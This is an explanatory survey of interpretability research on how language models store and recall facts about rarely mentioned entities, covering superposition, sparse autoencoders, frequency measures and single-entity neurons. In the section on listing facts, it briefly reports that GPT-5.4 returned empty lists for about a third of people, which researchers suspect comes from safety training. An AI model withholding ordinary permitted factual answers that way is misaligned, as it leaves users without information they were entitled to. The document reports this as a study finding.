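# Interpretable Features for Rare Entities in Language Models: How Coverage Depends on Training Frequency

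## Entities, features and sparse dictionaries

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Interpretability researchers study how the network computes its prediction, and they spend much of their time looking for internal units that each represent one thing, such as a language, a kind of programming error or a particular person. They easily find units for famous people and places, but seldom for obscure ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports this difference in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found units for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary of units they extracted from it.

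The model clearly had some information about the other boroughs too. What determines whether an entity gets its own unit, and what can we conclude about the model's memory when a search finds none? An entity here is any particular named thing, such as a person, place, organisation, work or chemical element. Head entities are those that a body of text mentions very often, and tail entities are those it mentions very rarely. Most entities are in the tail. Coverage is the share of entities on a list for which a search finds a unit specific to that entity. Much of the evidence links coverage to frequency, which is how often an entity's name occurs in the training text.

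### From text to activations

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "London" may be a single token, while a long or unusual name usually takes several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update from the vector at each token and adds it to that vector. The running vector is called the residual stream. The numbers the model computes at a given layer and token are its activations there.

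Each layer has two parts. The attention block carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and consists of many neurons. Leaving normalisation aside, a neuron compares the residual stream x with a reading vector rᵢ, passes the result through a nonlinear function σ, and writes a multiple of another vector oᵢ back into the stream:

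x → x + Σᵢ σ(rᵢ·x + bᵢ) oᵢ

A simple choice for σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron outputs zero unless the residual stream matches its reading vector well enough to outweigh the constant bᵢ.

When a name spans several tokens, the model has to combine them somewhere. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced this process in Google's open Gemma 2 models. Early attention heads merge the name into its last token. Later heads extract the entity's attributes from that token and move them to the position where the model has to produce its answer. Researchers looking for an entity's representation therefore usually read the residual stream at the last token of the name.

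### Features and superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons a poor place to look for features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Single coordinates of the residual stream are no better for this purpose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could rotate every vector in the stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read it without changing what the model computes. The paper therefore reserves the word "neuron" for units such as those of the MLP block, where the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately and so gives it a special status.

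The alternative is to look for directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each concept:

x ≈ Σⱼ vⱼ uⱼ

Here uⱼ is the direction for concept j, and vⱼ measures how strongly the concept is present in the text, for example 1 if the text is about Rwanda and 0 if not. From here on, "feature" means such a direction in the model's activations, whether or not anyone has found it.

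*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form is hard to refute, and evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models. The hypothesis therefore does not settle whether any particular tail entity has its own direction.

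An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but a language model deals with far more concepts than its layers have dimensions. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This works when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most texts.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose that the features mark mentions of two boroughs, Barnet and Bexley, and that the network stores one number, which is +1 for Barnet, −1 for Bexley, and the sum if both occur. A ReLU decoder that reads positive values as Barnet and negative values as Bexley gets every text right except those that mention both boroughs, where the values cancel and both seem absent. If each borough occurs independently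 in 1% of texts, one text in ten thousand mentions both. The expected squared error over the two features is then 0.0002, against 0.01 for a network that uses its one dimension only for Barnet. The nonlinear decoder is essential, because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Small networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, because the directions can't all be at right angles. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72°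 apart, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows that one active neighbour raises a readout from the correct value of 1 to 1.31.

Wide layers have room for many more features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most k of m features are active at once, a width on the order of k² log m is enough for a linear readout to recover each feature to within a fixed error. With k fixed, squaring the number of features from a million to a trillion only doubles this bound. A nonlinear procedure needs even less width, on the order of k log(m/k). Names fit the condition that few features are active at once, since a passage mentions a handful of them at most. However, the theorem concerns what a layer could hold, and does not guarantee that training will produce a feature for a name that occurs only twice.

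### How unevenly names occur

Under Zipf's law, the nth most common item in a collection occurs roughly 1/n times as often as the most common one. Suppose a corpus contains a million different names, and the most common name occurs a million times. The law then gives the following counts.

| Rank of the name | Mentions | Share of all mentions going to names up to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 7% |
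| 100 | 10,000 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |

The most frequently mentioned 0.1% of names account for half of all mentions, and 90% of names have fewer than ten mentions each. A test on well-known names therefore gives very little information about the typical name.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, made artificial training data with this property, using a slightly steeper curve in which frequency falls as rank to the power 1.1. On that curve, the millionth name would be about four million times rarer than the first. The error of their small networks levelled off while the networks were still acquiring neurons for single features, so a developer who watched only the error would have thought training was complete. The neurons acquired late were for rare features, which take a long time to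 learn and make little difference to the error.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions in superposition, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they stand for. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate neural network. Researchers run a finished language model over a large amount of text, collect the activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of a large dictionary. The units are called latents. Templeton and colleagues use the following form.

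The encoder computes how active each latent is on an activation x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The decoder adds up the latents' directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its activity, together with a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to make the following loss small, on average over the collected activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared error is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The sparsity penalty increases with the activities, and λ sets its weight relative to the squared error. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

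The encoder is deliberately simple. Stronger algorithms exist for this kind of problem, but Bricken and colleagues were concerned that they might recover features the model itself cannot access. An SAE resembles an MLP block and should be about as powerful as one.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Some of the unexplained variance may come from features for which the dictionary has no latent.

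The penalty pushes every latent's activity towards zero, even when the latent ought to be strongly active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Their TopK variant keeps the k most active latents on each token, sets all others to zero and trains on the squared error alone. The researcher chooses k directly instead of tuning λ. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than the ReLU version, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

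Both variants produce dead latents, which stay inactive over a large sample of text, usually 10 million tokens. The other latents are called alive. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead, which left about 12 million alive in the largest. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

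The test for dead latents is unreliable for rare entities. A latent that responded only to a name occurring once in a billion tokens would have about a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the test would almost always count it as dead.

### Features are not latents

Many papers, including those by Bricken et al. and Templeton et al., use "feature" for both the units of the dictionary and the directions in the model. Later work tends to distinguish the two. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" only for a concept that the model operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode it, and the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) makes a similar distinction. This matters for rare entities because whether the language model has a feature doesn't depend on any SAE, while latents are specific to one dictionary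 and can differ between training runs on the same activations.

Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, which corresponds to two latents in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest. All three dictionaries were trained on the same model, so the number of latents cannot be the number of features. A neat description of a latent also does not guarantee that the latent corresponds to a feature. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

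About 60% of London boroughs had a latent in one dictionary. The search did not measure how many had a feature in the model.

### What "memorised" can mean

The model's memory needs the same care, because "the model has memorised this entity" can mean four different things.

*Recognising a name* is the least demanding. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if Gemma 2 got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for latents that distinguish the two groups. One latent became active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the invented "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". When the researchers raised the activity of the "unknown" latent, the chat version of the smallest model refused nearly all of a set of questions about unknown entities and, in one example, a question about a well-known basketball player.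 These latents work across players, films, songs and cities, so they indicate whether a name is familiar but don't identify the entity.

A model *encodes* a fact if its parameters store it in some recoverable form. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by recreating the conditions of training. They give the model a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the answer, and ask it to complete the statement or to answer a question about it. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task are correct. Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because the tasks may miss a fact that the model stores.

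*Recalling a fact* means producing it in answer to a direct question, without the helpful passage. A model may correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues therefore count a fact as known only if the model mostly succeeds on all four of their questions, two in each direction. On their 2,150 facts, the strongest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% unless they first worked through intermediate steps. Listing the London boroughs is recall in the plain sense of answering a direct question.

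*Verbatim memorisation* is the ability to reproduce a passage of training text word for word, whatever the passage is about. A model might recite a paragraph that names the mayor of a small town but be unable to answer who the mayor was, or it might give the mayor's name without being able to reproduce any sentence about the town. The encoding test of Calderon and colleagues comes close to verbatim reproduction because it supplies the original wording, but the model only has to supply the missing entity, and any phrasing of it counts.

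## How often an entity appears, and what the model learns about it

How much a model stores about an entity, and how much of that it can produce, varies with how often the training text mentions the entity. This frequency is hard to measure because an entity can have several names or share a name with other entities, and because most developers do not publish their training data.

### Counting names

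The simplest way to count how often an entity appears is to search the corpus for its name, which requires an index if the corpus is large. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, built a suffix array over RedPajama, an open training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Communist Manifesto" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program can count them by finding the first and the last. A binary search, which halves the range left to search at each step, finds either one in about 40 steps.

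String search overcounts an entity's mentions when different things share a name. "Buffalo" can mean a city in New York, its American football team or an animal. The search also misses mentions, such as when a text calls the team "the Bills" or just "the team". Adding aliases to the query finds more of the missed mentions but also brings in more false matches. For example, Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, lists "City of Light" as an alias of Buffalo, but the phrase is also a common name for Paris.

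Shared names distort the counts of tail entities most. If 20 texts mention an obscure musician and 20,000 mention a politician of the same name, string search gives the musician a count of 20,020, which wrongly places the musician among the head entities.

A total for the whole corpus also omits when each text appeared in training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts mentions up to each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and merges variants such as "U.S.A." and "the U.S." into one count. Counts from the actual training batches are the right ones when the model is only partly trained, or when the developer repeated the corpus or used only part of it. They require open data in a known order, which the OLMo-2 family provides, and they still rely on matching names.

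### Linking mentions to entities

Entity linking deals with shared names by assigning each mention to an entry in a catalogue. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, did this for the whole of English Wikipedia and trained 12 models on the result, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters each. They combined three sources:

- Hyperlinks in the articles are the most reliable source, because human editors add them. Editors usually link only the first mention of an entity in an article, however.
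- A linking model compares the text around each further name with descriptions of the candidate entities.
- A coreference model groups expressions that refer to the same thing, so that "the team" receives the identifier of the Buffalo Bills.

This gave 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in 3.6 billion tokens of text.

To compare linking with string search, the team retrieved passages for 1,000 entities with each method and asked a language model to judge up to 100 passages per entity. Linking found more correct passages for 66–80% of the entities, depending on the string search method. Its precision, the share of retrieved passages that mention the entity, stayed above 97% as the number of passages grew. Precision fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the main name, and to 27% for a search that ignored case and included aliases. Linking did better for head entities,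 tail entities and the "torso" between them, and torso and tail together make up 99.7% of the entities in Wikipedia.

The comparison is more informative about rare entities than about common ones. When both methods return thousands of passages, a sample of 100 from each shows only which method is more precise. For an entity with a few dozen passages, the judge sees all of them, so mentions that a method missed also affect the result. The judge also had trouble with pronouns, because a passage that refers to Donald Trump only as "his" does not show who is meant. This may be why the score hardly changed when the team left out coreference, although coreference contributed to 310 million of the 400 million mentions.

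Linking takes a lot of compute. The annotation took eight H100 processors five days, and at that speed RedPajama, which is about 360 times larger, would take them five years. Zhang and colleagues object that linking introduces extraction errors and covers only named entities, so it can't count how often a line such as "I think, therefore I am" appears. It also misses the rarest entities, since a person without an entry in the catalogue has no identifier to link to.

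### Page views and other stand-ins

When the training data are secret, researchers use public measures of popularity instead, such as the number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page or the number of statements about it in Wikidata. Page views reflect what people look up, which may differ from what they write about. Statement counts partly reflect editors' effort and automated imports.

Gottesman and colleagues compared page views with actual counts of mentions as predictors of their largest model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about 11,000 entities of varying popularity. They looked at the page views of the subject and of the answer, the number of passages that mention each, and the number that mention both. The number of passages that mention both correlated best with accuracy, and this was also true for models trained on much broader text than Wikipedia.

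The joint count, which is the number of passages that mention two things together, can differ widely from an entity's own count. Suppose that 10,000 training passages mention a politician, but only three of them also name her first employer. She is a head entity, but a model has had little chance to learn that fact. If a village appears in only 12 passages and each one names its province, the training data still pairs the village with its province four times as often as it pairs the politician with her employer. A model can therefore have learned some facts about obscure entities while lacking facts about famous ones.

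Co-occurrence still only approximates how often texts state a fact, because a passage can mention two entities without saying how they are connected. For example, many texts mention France with Rome as well as with Paris. The co-occurrence count is also relevant to whether a model represents a relation as a linear map.

### Recall falls with popularity

The finding that language models do badly on rare entities comes mainly from two papers. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) used entity linking and found that models answer fewer questions correctly when the entities are rare in the pretraining text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the PopQA dataset and found that accuracy rises with an entity's Wikipedia page views.

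Small models can be much better at common facts than at rare ones. The 1-billion-parameter model of Gottesman and colleagues correctly answered 66% of the PopQA questions whose subject and answer often occur together, but only 7.4% of all PopQA questions, most of which concern rare facts. SmolLM-1.7B, which was trained on far more text, scored 73% and 14.9%. Within the LMEnt family, larger models were better at facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer facts.

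Counts that are not tied to an entity predict accuracy much less well. Zhang and colleagues averaged the corpus counts of all short token sequences in a question and used the average to predict whether a model trained on RedPajama would answer correctly. On open questions, the best such measures scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the sequences they counted, such as "Published on Feb", have little to do with the question's topic. The frequency of the model's own answer was not a simple predictor either, because very common answers were often wrong.

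Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested larger models without fixed questions, giving each model an entity's name and asking it to list every fact it could. They compared each list with a reference collection made up of the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Recall is the share of facts in the collection that the list covers, and precision is the share of listed facts that the collection supports. The table gives the results for 600 entities, grouped by their number of Wikidata statements.

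| Model | Measure | 10–19 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 covered clearly more facts about the most popular entities than about less popular ones, while Llama 4 Scout covered few facts in any popularity group. However, the lists depend on the prompt as well as on what a model has stored. The prompt gives the expected number of facts as 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones, which encourages shorter lists for obscure entities.

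Models also differ in how often they return an empty list. In a separate test by subject area, GPT-5.4 did so for 32 of 100 people, and for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other area. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes it withhold answers about people. Reasoning effort also matters, even though it doesn't change a model's stored knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 17% of the reference facts at low effort and 31% at high effort, and left 90 of 500 lists empty at low effort and 15 at high effort.

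When the researchers asked about 100 entities that do not exist, DeepSeek V3.2 made up 1,944 facts about 43 of them, and GPT-5.4 made up 213 about 22. This difference in guessing may help explain why DeepSeek V3.2 was least precise on the least popular entities, while GPT-5.4 was most precise on them.

Even the entities in the least popular group are far from the rarest, because Giordano and Razniewski only used entities with at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

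### Missing facts or failed recall

If a model leaves a fact off its list, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have failed to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test is meant to distinguish these cases by giving the model the passage that leads up to the answer. They drew their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and asked 13 models each question eight times.

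To study rarity, they compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were as follows.

| Share of facts | Least viewed pages | Most viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
| Known without thinking, among encoded facts | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21 points |
| Known with or without thinking, among encoded facts | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

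When Gemini 3 Pro answered without first writing out intermediate steps ("thinking"), it recalled about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, but recalled the encoded rare facts at the same rate as before, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from recall. The pattern was similar in all the frontier models tested.

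Calderon and colleagues conclude that frontier models have stored most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. Many researchers had instead attributed poor performance on rare facts to limited capacity, which leaves a model without room to store them all. The results suggest that this older explanation still holds for small models. Google's Gemma 3 models failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. In the three smallest Gemma models, the gap between rare and popular facts was not substantially larger for recall than for encoding.

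How far the conclusion holds for large models depends on the encoding test, which has some weaknesses. One is that its standard is lower than the standard for knowledge. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks with the passage, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions without the passage. Suppose that a model has a 96% chance of passing any single question about a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one, with or without the passage. If the outcomes were independent, 99.8% of popular and 98.8% of rare facts would count as encoded, but the model would pass all four questions for only 85% of popular and 63% of rare facts. The last two figures are almost exactly those of Gemini 3 Pro, even though no fact in this example is harder to recall than to complete.

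A model that answers one question about a fact will usually answer the others, so real outcomes are not independent and the actual distortion must be smaller. Another of the paper's results avoids part of the problem. Two of the four questions ask for the same entity as the encoding tasks, and GPT-5 passed both for only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. So the passage probably does help, but it is unclear how much of the 21-point gap would remain if both standards were equally strict.

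Guessing is another possible source of error. The passages have about 116 words on average, and some may contain enough clues for a model to work out an answer it has not stored. One of the facts is that the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. A model that knew the film's director and year might guess this. If a model stores a share s of the facts and correctly guesses a share g of the rest, the test will report

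s + (1 − s)g

Suppose Gemini 3 Pro could guess half of the facts it lacks (g = 0.5). The measured 94.5% for rare facts would then mean that 89% are stored, and the 99.5% for popular facts would mean that 99% are. The encoding gap doubles, but most rare facts are still stored. The stored share of rare facts would fall to half only if the model could guess about 89% of the facts it lacked.

To limit guessing, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to select facts that a reader could not guess from the passage, and they turned thinking off during the encoding tasks. The smallest Gemma model passed the test for only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't make the answers obvious. But larger models are also better at guessing. The obvious control would be to test the models on facts too recent to be in the training data, but the paper doesn't report one.

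The facts are also less rare than the word "rare" suggests. They all come from Wikipedia, which developers probably prioritize in training, and the main facts on a page with few views may still appear in many other texts. The study therefore supports the claim that frontier models store most of the facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia's less popular pages. It does not cover people or places that appear in only one or two documents.

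### Why thinking helps with rare facts

Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and by 11 points for popular ones. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. According to Calderon and colleagues, thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has stored. For example, a model asked where Oasis first played might start by writing down what it knows about the band's early years in Manchester. This text then partly substitutes for the missing passage in helping the model recall the answer.

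Calderon and colleagues rule out that thinking merely produces more varied answers, some of which happen to be right, because these models became more consistent over the eight attempts. Inference from related facts is harder to rule out. If a model can infer a fact from a Wikipedia passage, it may also be able to infer it from what it writes while thinking. The fact would then pass the encoding test and count as "recovered" by thinking, even though the model had never stored it. Calderon and colleagues accept that inference could account for part of the pattern but consider it less likely because none of the questions needs several steps of reasoning.

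Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the answer was the entity that comes second in the source text, but only 74% when the answer was the entity that comes first. Questions asking for the first entity were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form, so GPT-5 could often recognise a name that it could not produce.

### Experiments that change the frequency

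Popular entities have more mentions than obscure ones, but they also differ in other ways, such as having longer articles and more texts that repeat the same facts. To measure the effect of frequency itself, researchers have to change it directly. Chan and colleagues trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch and asked them to compare two entities, for example whether France or Brazil is the larger country. Brazil is about 15 times larger, but the OLMo-2 corpus mentions it 67 million times and France 212 million times, so a model that picks the country mentioned more often will answer incorrectly.

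Models of this size don't learn the task from natural text alone, so the researchers added synthetic sentences that state correct comparisons. At every checkpoint they fitted a regression to the model's choices:

P(model picks the first entity) = logistic(a + b log(n₁/n₂) + c log(v₁/v₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the number of times each entity has been mentioned so far, v₁ and v₂ are their true areas, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The researchers gave the model each pair in both orders, so the constant a measures its bias toward the first or second entity named in the question. They measured how much a term matters by removing it and checking how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices.

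With synthetic sentences making up 0.1% of the data, the models went through three phases. At first they mostly picked the more frequent country, a phase that peaked at step 200 and ended by step 1,000. They then favoured the country in a particular position in the question. The true areas began to affect their answers only after about 2,500 steps. Picking the more frequent country is a reasonable shortcut early on because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

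The researchers then selected texts so that all countries had roughly the same number of mentions, which made the frequency phase much weaker. When they evened out the synthetic sentences as well, the phase almost disappeared, and the models learned the correct comparison earlier and relied on it more. With the natural, uneven distribution, models were more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent country, and this difference lasted until late in training.

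The experiment shows that the distribution of names changes what a model learns, but it has limits as evidence about rare entities. Changing how often each name appeared required changing the texts, for instance using fewer about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar, so the topics changed too. The regression shows how a model chooses between two names, but it doesn't test whether the model has stored either country's area. Countries are also head entities. Even Luxembourg, which the paper gives as an example of a less frequent country, has 6.8 million mentions in the OLMo-2 corpus.

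The same phases appear in the OLMo-2 models, which the team could only observe. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, entity frequency best explained its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine where the model must pick the smaller value, so the more frequent entity is usually the wrong answer. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas. The 13-billion model began to do so after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. Models respond to familiar names very early in training, so a correct answer about a well-known entity may come from that familiarity.

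### Learning and forgetting

Invented facts give researchers even more control, because they can't appear elsewhere in the training data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted such facts into the training text to track how a model learns and forgets them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?*, trained models on made-up biographies. The models' performance plateaued before they could recall precise details, and the length of the plateau depended on how evenly the training data covered the people.

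Gottesman and colleagues followed the same process in natural text, without changing any frequencies. They tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps and counted how many passages had mentioned both subject and answer since the previous test. The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. It learned 8% of the facts that had appeared in one to ten passages, and it forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared in more than a thousand. How often a fact appears therefore doesn't determine whether a model learns it or still has it at the end of training.

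Timing and wording may account for some of the difference. The model learned most in the last 20,000 steps, even though training changes its parameters least at that stage. Among facts with more than ten joint passages, those the model answered correctly had a somewhat higher share of passages that named both entities, rather than using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". The rarest facts showed no such difference because all their passages named both entities.

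Frequent facts were also harder to override. The team gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and asked it to complete the same sentence. Early in training, it repeated the false answer in 58–78% of cases. After about one pass through the data, it was much less likely to do so when the subject and true answer often occurred together, but it still repeated false answers more readily for pairs that rarely did.

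## Neurons that respond to a single entity

The simplest way for a model to represent an entity would be to use one neuron for it. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, but if some respond to only one entity, researchers could switch them off or turn them up and see how the model's answers change. Neuroscientists call a brain cell that responds to a single entity a grandmother cell. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), the idea began as a joke in a 1969 lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin. In the joke, a surgeon erases a patient's memory of his mother by deleting one cell, then goes looking for grandmother cells.

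Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven language models for what they call entity cells. These are MLP neurons that respond selectively and consistently to one entity and write a representation of it into the residual stream. The clearest results come from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

A model the size of Qwen2.5-7B has too few MLP neurons to have a separate one for every entity in its training data. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 18,944 MLP neurons each, or about 530,000 in total, and Gottesman and colleagues counted more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia alone. Even if every neuron responded to exactly one entity, over 92% of those entities would have no neuron.

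### How the search works

The search uses short prompts of the form "The [attribute] of [entity]", such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". A neuron that responds to the entity should be about equally active whichever attribute the prompt mentions. Yona and colleagues listed 100 attributes but used only two prompts per entity. On each prompt, they recorded the activation *a* of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name.

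Some neurons are much more active than others on any text, so the team first put the activations on a common scale. They ran the model on 399 generic sentence fragments, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activation at the last token. The normalised activation is

z = (a − μ) / σ

The stability score of a neuron for an entity is

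S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The mean and standard deviation here are calculated over the prompts about that entity, and both formulas add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model is the candidate for the entity's cell.

Suppose a neuron has μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, and its activations on two prompts about Paris are 2.9 and 3.5. Its normalised activations are then 9 and 11. Their mean is 10, their standard deviation (half the difference between them) is 1, and the score is 10² / 1 = 100. The table compares this neuron, A, with two others.

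| Neuron | z on prompt 1 | z on prompt 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.05 | 0.05 | 328 |

Neuron B is not selected because its activity depends heavily on the attribute, which the score is designed to penalise. Neuron C is selected, even though it is less than half as active as A, because its two values are almost equal. Among half a million neurons, some will produce nearly equal values by chance. This would happen much less often with 20 prompts than with two, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that two prompts can give unstable results for individual entities.

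They ran the search for 200 popular entities from PopQA, mostly countries, cities, famous people and well-known films. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The ranking covers all 28 layers, so the search could have picked neurons in later ones, but the score probably favours early layers. In "The origin of Paris", the word "origin" can affect the activations at "Paris" only through attention, which has been applied only a few times by the early layers. Activations there should vary less between prompts, which raises the score. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the models from other families the top neurons were generally deeper and spread over more layers.

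### Suppressing and injecting a neuron

A high score shows only that a neuron's activity correlates with a name. To test whether the neuron affects the model's answers, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity, with its answers for unfamiliar names as a baseline. At a factor of −3, the recall score for Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 when they suppressed his candidate neuron, while the score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996.

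A candidate passes the test if suppressing it substantially reduces recall for its own entity without disrupting the model in general. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed, including 56 of the 82 for places and 26 of the 48 for people.

The team interprets these results as showing that the neurons are necessary for recall. A factor of 0 would remove a neuron's contribution, but the test uses −3, which makes the neuron write three times its usual output in the opposite direction. This could disturb recall even if the model would manage well without the neuron.

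The injection test does the reverse, activating the neuron where the name is missing. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activations at X to an average over many entities. They then changed the candidate neuron's activation to

m + α(v − m)

Here m is the neuron's value in the average, v is its value when the real name is present, and α is the injection strength. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the five most probable next tokens, a measure called pass@5.

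The 131 entities that had passed the suppression test came with 262 questions, of which the model answered 109 correctly by this measure when the name was present. On those 109 questions, the model answered 63.3% correctly when the team injected the right neuron, compared with 1.8% for either the average alone or another entity's neuron. Using several neurons instead of one made little difference, with 41 of 79 entities passing with a single neuron and 42 with several.

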